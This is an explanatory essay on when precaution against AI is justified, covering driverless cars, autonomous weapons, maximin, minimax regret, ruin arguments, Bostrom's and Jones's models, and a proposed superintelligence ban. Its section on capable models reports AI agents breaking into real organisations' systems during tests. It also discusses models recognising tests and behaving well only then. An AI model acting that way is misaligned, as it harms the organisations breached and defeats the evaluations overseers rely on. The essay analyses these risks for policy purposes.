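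But people have good reasons for some of these demands. An excellent driver would be less safe in a car that drove only slightly better than the average driver. People may also doubt a company's safety figures, or worry about a fault that affects every car at once. A safety margin is a sensible response to both concerns, and it should shrink as independent evidence accumulates. Survey respondents were asked to take the level of safety as given, but they may not have put such doubts aside, so the results can't establish how much of the extra demand is bias.

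Asking what would change a person's mind can show whether her objection is about safety. If she wants a self-driving car to be twice as safe as a human driver because its record is short, ten more years of good results should satisfy her. If no record would be good enough, her objection has some other basis.

A preference is also a weaker justification when acting on it affects other people. A person can refuse to ride in a driverless car for any reason, but to keep the cars off the road, she needs a reason she could give to the people human drivers will kill.

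### Autonomous weapons

The clearest version of an objection unrelated to errors comes from the debate over weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends such weapons by comparing them with soldiers. He argues that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself and doesn't feel anger, panic or a desire for revenge. He cites a 2006 U.S. Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Arkin doesn't expect robots to be perfect, but he wants them to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and he has supported a moratorium until they can.

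Some of his opponents doubt that a machine can reliably tell a fighter from a farmer with a rifle. Better technology could answer that objection. Others, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, hold that a decision to kill requires human judgment, and that delegating it to a machine is wrong in itself. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, raised a similar concern about human dignity in 2013. On this view, it would be wrong to use even a weapon that met a zero-error standard by never hitting a civilian and killing only enemy soldiers it could lawfully kill.

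Arkin's supporters can reply that there is little dignity in being killed by a shell fired from 20 miles away or by a furious soldier. If robots would kill two civilians in a village and soldiers would kill 10, the villagers might well prefer the robots. Opponents can answer that a human soldier can refuse an order or show mercy, and that a world without that possibility would be worse even if fewer civilians died in each battle. Choosing between these positions means weighing the risk of more civilian deaths against killing without human judgment.

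A comparison of errors per attack could also mislead. If autonomous weapons halved civilian deaths per attack, but governments launched three times as many attacks because their own soldiers were no longer in danger, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Arkin's case is incomplete unless it includes the deaths from those additional attacks.

The dignity objection is much weaker against driverless cars and AI prescribing than against autonomous weapons designed to kill. A car that hits a pedestrian has failed at its task, and renewing a blood-pressure prescription doesn't involve deciding whether the patient should live.

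## When strong precaution is justified

Comparing harms can justify delaying an AI system for a long time, or even banning it, if the possible disaster is large enough. This can hold even when the disaster is unlikely and people will die because of the delay.

### A delay that costs 2,000 lives

Suppose a new AI system has probability p of causing a disaster that kills a million people. Two more years of safety work would halve p. But the system would help doctors treat disease, and 2,000 people it could have saved would die during the delay.

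The delay prevents an expected 500,000p deaths (half of p times a million). It is worth 2,000 lives if p is above 0.4%:

| p | Expected deaths the delay prevents | Deaths the delay causes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 50 | 2,000 | Go ahead |
| 0.4% | 2,000 | 2,000 | Equal |
| 1% | 5,000 | 2,000 | Delay |
| 10% | 50,000 | 2,000 | Delay |

Two people can agree on everything here except p and still reach opposite conclusions. They need evidence about p, and pointing out that all AI systems make mistakes or that every technology carries some risk doesn't provide any.

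They only need a reason to think that p is above or below 0.4%. If half of a panel of equally credible experts say 0.01% and the other half say 2%, the average is about 1%, which favors the delay. The threshold also depends on how much the delay would reduce p. If two years of work would cut p by only a tenth, p would have to be above 2% to justify waiting, and if the engineers would learn nothing, no value of p could justify it.

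### Maximin

Sometimes nobody can say even roughly what p is. Maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, doesn't require any probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two options, where higher numbers are better:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 | 5 |

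Maximin favors A because A's worst outcome is 6 and B's is 5. But if Scenario 1 has a 99% probability, B is worth 14.9 on average and A only 6.99. Following maximin then means giving up a 99% chance of gaining 8 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

Maximin is also less cautious than it looks. In the example of the two-year delay, the worst outcome is a million deaths without the delay and 1,002,000 with it, because the disaster might still happen afterward. The delay is therefore the worse choice under maximin, even if p is 90%. A precaution is the better choice only if it rules the disaster out, as a permanent ban would if everyone obeyed it.

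### Gardiner's four conditions

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, argued that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

1. Nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes, or the estimates are extremely unreliable.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
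4. The threats are realistic.

His everyday example is a homeowner who insures her house against fire. She pays a premium she will hardly miss and is protected from losing everything. She can reasonably do this without knowing how likely a fire is.

The second condition is often the hardest to meet. Catriona McKinnon, who defends precaution against climate change, compares the worst result of acting, which she calls "Unnecessary Expenditure", with the worst result of not acting, a "Methane Nightmare" in which survival on Earth becomes very difficult. It is fairly easy to argue that the benefits of skipping a precaution matter little when the precaution costs only money, but much harder when it keeps a treatment from people who are ill.

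The first and fourth conditions are compatible if people can judge a threat to be realistic without being able to estimate its probability. The philosopher David Resnik argues that they can, because a threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a known mechanism or a similar past case.

When all four conditions hold, comparing expected harms will usually support the same precaution, as it did for suspect color additives. Even someone who rejects maximin can therefore use Gardiner's conditions to judge when a comparative standard should lead to strong precaution.

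### Minimax regret

Unlike maximin, the minimax regret rule takes forgone benefits into account. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any option could have achieved in the same circumstances. A decision-maker following the rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists hold three different opinions about what would happen. The death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to the animals −5, with the regrets in brackets:

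| | Only iron can save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 (0) | −5 (5) | −17 (5) |
| Do nothing | −12 (7) | 0 (0) | −12 (0) |

The largest regret is 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favors adding iron. Maximin favors doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a version of the precautionary principle because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson prefers maximin, arguing that precaution means avoiding the worst case.

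Minimax regret, unlike maximin, favors the two-year delay. If the disaster would happen only without the delay, going ahead has a regret of 998,000 deaths, while the regret of delaying is never more than 2,000. But minimax regret still favors the delay if p is one in a billion, when delaying would result in 2,000 deaths to prevent an expected 0.0005. Neither rule uses p, so each gives the same answer about this delay whatever the value of p.

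Minimax regret is also odd because adding an option that nobody following the rule would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone suggests a third option for the lake, which scores 0 if the lake would otherwise die anyway and −30 in the other two cases. This option would not be chosen, but it raises the largest regret to 17 for adding iron and 12 for doing nothing, so someone following the rule would now do nothing instead of adding iron.

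### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Another argument for precaution is that some decisions are permanent. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own if people will know more later.

A developer can offer an AI model through its own website and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, which anyone can copy and nobody can recall. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is good, with a benefit of 10, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous. A dangerous model does 5 units of harm before the developer can take it off the website, but 60 if the weights are public. Waiting a year would reveal which kind it is and cost 1 unit of the benefit:

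| | Release now | Wait a year, then release only if good |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Published weights | 3 | 8.1 |

Although the probabilities are the same in both rows, the developer should put the model on the website now and wait to publish the weights.

Sunstein accepts a version of this argument but warns that a precaution can be irreversible too. The 2,000 deaths during the two-year delay are as irreversible as any the disaster would cause. A ban may also be hard to undo if the specialists have left for other jobs by the time it ends. So irreversibility favors waiting only when waiting keeps more options open than it closes and people will use the time to learn something.

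### Ruin

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four colleagues made a stronger argument in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). A gambler who loses everything can't play again, so a favorable average is no use to someone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin. If an activity has a constant chance r of ruin each year, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If an activity carries a one in 1,000 risk of ruin each year, the chance of avoiding ruin is 90% after a century but only 37% after a thousand years, and it keeps falling towards zero. Taleb and his colleagues conclude that no benefit can justify such an activity.

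They limit the argument to harm that could spread worldwide and that nobody could recover from. They apply it to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, because they think damage from a nuclear accident would stay more local. A prescribing tool that sometimes kills a patient doesn't come close to ruin in this sense.

Their example drew a lot of criticism because they offered little evidence that modified crops could ruin the planet. In 2016 the U.S. National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than other foods. The argument works only if ruin is a realistic possibility.

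The mathematics also assumes that the risk never falls. If the chance of ruin is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total stays below 2% however long the activity continues. People may also face ruin without the technology, for example from a pandemic it could have stopped. Like Peterson's strike-out rule, a rule against any chance of ruin would then reject every option. A rule that minimizes the chance of ruin avoids this problem, but it again requires comparing the options, using estimates of p.

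### A prescribing tool and a car fleet

Here is how Gardiner's conditions apply to three kinds of AI:

| Condition | Prescribing tool | Cars with shared software | Most capable general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities unknown | No, after trials | Only for a fault in every car | Yes |
| Extra gains matter little | No | No | Disputed |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Some deaths, as with doctors | Depends on the size of the fleet | Yes |
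| Realistic threat | Yes | Yes | Disputed, but more evidence than before |

A tool that renews common prescriptions does not meet the first two conditions. Researchers can measure how often it injures patients, and patients lose a lot if a safer way of prescribing stays off the market. Maximin also would not help anyone choose between the tool and a doctor, because the worst outcome for a patient is death in either case.

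The ordinary crash rate of driverless cars is well known, but no such record exists for a fault or cyberattack that affects every car at once. Suppose a bad update causes one car in 100 to kill someone before engineers can stop the fleet. That would kill 40 people in a fleet of 4,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's, and a million people in a fleet of 100 million. The same software could therefore be acceptable in a small fleet but justify strong precaution in a very large one.

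That precaution can stop short of banning the cars. As with the shared hospital software, updates could go to a small group of cars first. But an attacker might wait until the whole fleet had the faulty software, so a large fleet would also need an independent way of stopping the cars. Both measures are small burdens compared with giving up the cars, so they would be worthwhile even if the chance of such a fault were very small.

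### Evidence about the most capable models

Gardiner's conditions fit the most capable general-purpose models much better. In 2026 several of them did things during tests that their developers had not expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. They were also running without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released models.

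One of these incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed it. A later search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

In July an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that this surprised officials and that OpenAI said in August it would slow its development of new models. In September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was a delay rather than a ban, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

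These incidents show that models can act outside the limits their testers think they have set. This makes the threat of a disaster that kills a million people harder to dismiss as far-fetched, even though a break-in at a software company is far less serious.

The probability of a disaster is still unknown. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning that a model broadly pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is "very unlikely" to exist unnoticed in its models. The company thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. "Very unlikely" could reasonably mean 5% or 0.1%, which are on opposite sides of the threshold in the delay example.

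METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

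That reassurance will weaken as models improve, and their current abilities are already hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not reliably run advanced research projects lasting several weeks by itself.

People with access to confidential data are uncertain too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low, but found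 it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How many clean tests are enough

One way to reduce this uncertainty is to test a model many times and see whether it does anything harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many tests without a single harmful result would justify deployment. The answer depends on three things:

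- h, the share of tests in which an unsafe model would do harm;
- L, how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one;
- O, the odds that the model is unsafe, before any testing.

If an acceptable model would do harm half as often as an unsafe one, the number of clean tests is roughly

n = 2 × ln(L × O) / h

where ln is the natural logarithm. With L at 100 and even odds (O = 1), the exact calculation gives the middle column below. The last column follows the 3/n rule:

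| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Clean tests to justify deployment | Clean tests for under a 5% chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 29,956 |

Allowing for a much worse disaster takes surprisingly few extra tests. Raising L from 100 to a million only triples the number of tests needed, because the formula uses the logarithm of L. The rarity of the harm matters far more, since a harm ten times rarer requires ten times as many tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 dangerous requests, is large enough to catch a model that does harm once in 100 tests. But a model that does harm once in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of passing all 520.

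The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that they reveal harm whenever the model would cause it in real use. If they reveal only a tenth of that harm, testers need ten times as many tests. If a dangerous model can recognize a test and behave well during it, no number of clean tests will expose the danger. Kaur therefore wants developers to run their tests on a model they know is dangerous and report how often the tests catch it.

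Better tests can provide far more evidence than additional ones. Suppose a team of experts would get harmful behavior out of 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team would then be nine times as likely to fail with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary tests to provide the same evidence as one such failure if an unsafe model does harm once in 1,000 tests.

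Most tests also examine single attempts, while a model in use can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) analyzes dangerous tasks with several steps. Suppose a task has four steps and each attempt at a step has a one in 1,000 chance of success. If the model has to start again after every failure, its chance of finishing within 1,000 attempts is about one in a billion. If it can save its progress, the chance is about 1.9%. Testers who tried each step ten times would see no successes 96% of the time, so they would probably conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

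### Bostrom's case against a long halt

Opponents of a halt disagree most with the second condition, that people care little about the extra gains. Hunt and Yampolskiy compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging.

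In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it doesn't kill everyone. If x is the probability that it does, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that developers should accept a 97% risk, because they could wait for a safer system. His next model balances the deaths that occur during a delay against the improvement in safety. His formula gives these optimal delays:

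| Risk of extinction if launched now | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 15 months |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 20 months |

The longest delays are justified when safety work makes steady but moderate progress. Waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if the work will soon be done. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until a superintelligent system is nearly ready and then pausing, because researchers will learn most from studying the actual system. So even Bostrom's case against a halt supports a pause of months or years in many situations.

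The model counts only people alive today, and Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out future generations. Suppose a trillion people will live after us, for 80 years each, as long as AI doesn't cause extinction. Their lives add up to 10,000 years for each of the 8 billion people alive now. Adding that to both sides of Bostrom's inequality lowers the limit from 97% to about 12%. With 10 trillion future people, the limit is about 1.3%. Bostrom could reply that superintelligence would also protect future people from other dangers, which would raise the limit again.

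Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence. Nobody could opt out of the launch the way a patient can refuse risky surgery.

Average life expectancy also doesn't show who gains. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that x could stand for the share of people who die. Under the first model, a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would then be acceptable, because if the surviving 4% each get 1,400 years, the average rises to 56. He leaves questions of distribution to later parts of the paper and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A critic on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would still quote *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as a general case for speed. Bostrom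 answered that he was examining one part of a more complex moral view and would not endorse that part by itself.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones reached a more cautious result by looking mainly at income. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes his model. In the model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, which raises incomes about 50-fold in 40 years, but it also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, or about a one-in-three chance over the 40 years.

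Jones found that people would accept this gamble if every doubling of their income gave them the same increase in well-being. But if the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they would do best never to use the AI. People who are more averse to risk would stop sooner.

He also found that longer lives change the acceptable risk of extinction much more than higher incomes do. If AI halved death rates, the risk that cautious people would accept would rise from 4% to 25% or more. The second condition may hold for someone who has plenty of money, because she gains little from more, but it is unlikely to hold for someone with a fatal disease that AI could cure.

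Jones doesn't present these figures as predictions, and nobody knows whether the yearly risk is 1%, 2% or almost nothing. In his model, raising the risk by one percentage point changes the result from 40 years of AI to none. This is a strong reason to spend money on finding out what the risk is and reducing it, whichever side of the threshold it turns out to be on.

### Less careful developers

Another argument against a halt is that somebody worse will take over. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends his company's strategy along these lines in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry, and can do so far more effectively if its models are among the best.

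Suppose a careful company's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 3% chance. If the rival will build its model only if the careful company withdraws, withdrawing increases the risk of disaster when the rival is more than one-third likely to step in. But if the rival will build its model either way, the careful company only adds a second source of danger by staying.

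Competition may also make both companies less careful. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility and had made other costly decisions for safety. Mowshowitz comments that a company can be the best of the available options and still fall short of what the situation requires.

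*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives another reason not to leave the decision to developers. In the model, a risk of a few percent can be a reasonable gamble for humanity, but people who care only about their own survival should accept even larger risks. Making AI somewhat safer could therefore persuade selfish developers to launch it sooner.

The argument that less careful developers would replace a company that halts is similar to the argument from marginal risk. Both are good arguments against a single company halting by itself, but much weaker ones against a rule for all companies. An international agreement would leave less careful developers the fewest places to go. Bostrom warns that it would also be the hardest to end once the danger had passed, and that enforcing it might require a dangerously powerful authority.

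### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

These considerations apply to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2026. Congress has not passed it. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

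The ban on superintelligence has the strongest justification. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a disaster, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the incidents of 2026 make the threat more realistic. Supporters still have to answer Bostrom's point about the people superintelligence might save. They could do so more easily if the ban had a clear end condition, such as the development of tests that reliably catch dangerous models, because it would then only delay superintelligence.

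The ban on precursors is harder to defend if, according to Reason's headline, the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Those systems have known benefits and a growing safety record, so many of them do not meet the first two conditions. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. This ban would leave most existing uses alone and target a development whose consequences are especially hard to predict.

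The value of the pause depends on what companies in other countries do. Suppose half of the risk in the delay example comes from American companies and half from companies abroad. If an American pause halves only the American half, total risk falls by a quarter, and p has to be above 0.8% instead of 0.4% to justify the 2,000 deaths from the delay. If foreign companies take fewer precautions to get ahead, and their half of the risk grows by 50%, the pause will lead to 2,000 deaths without reducing the total risk.
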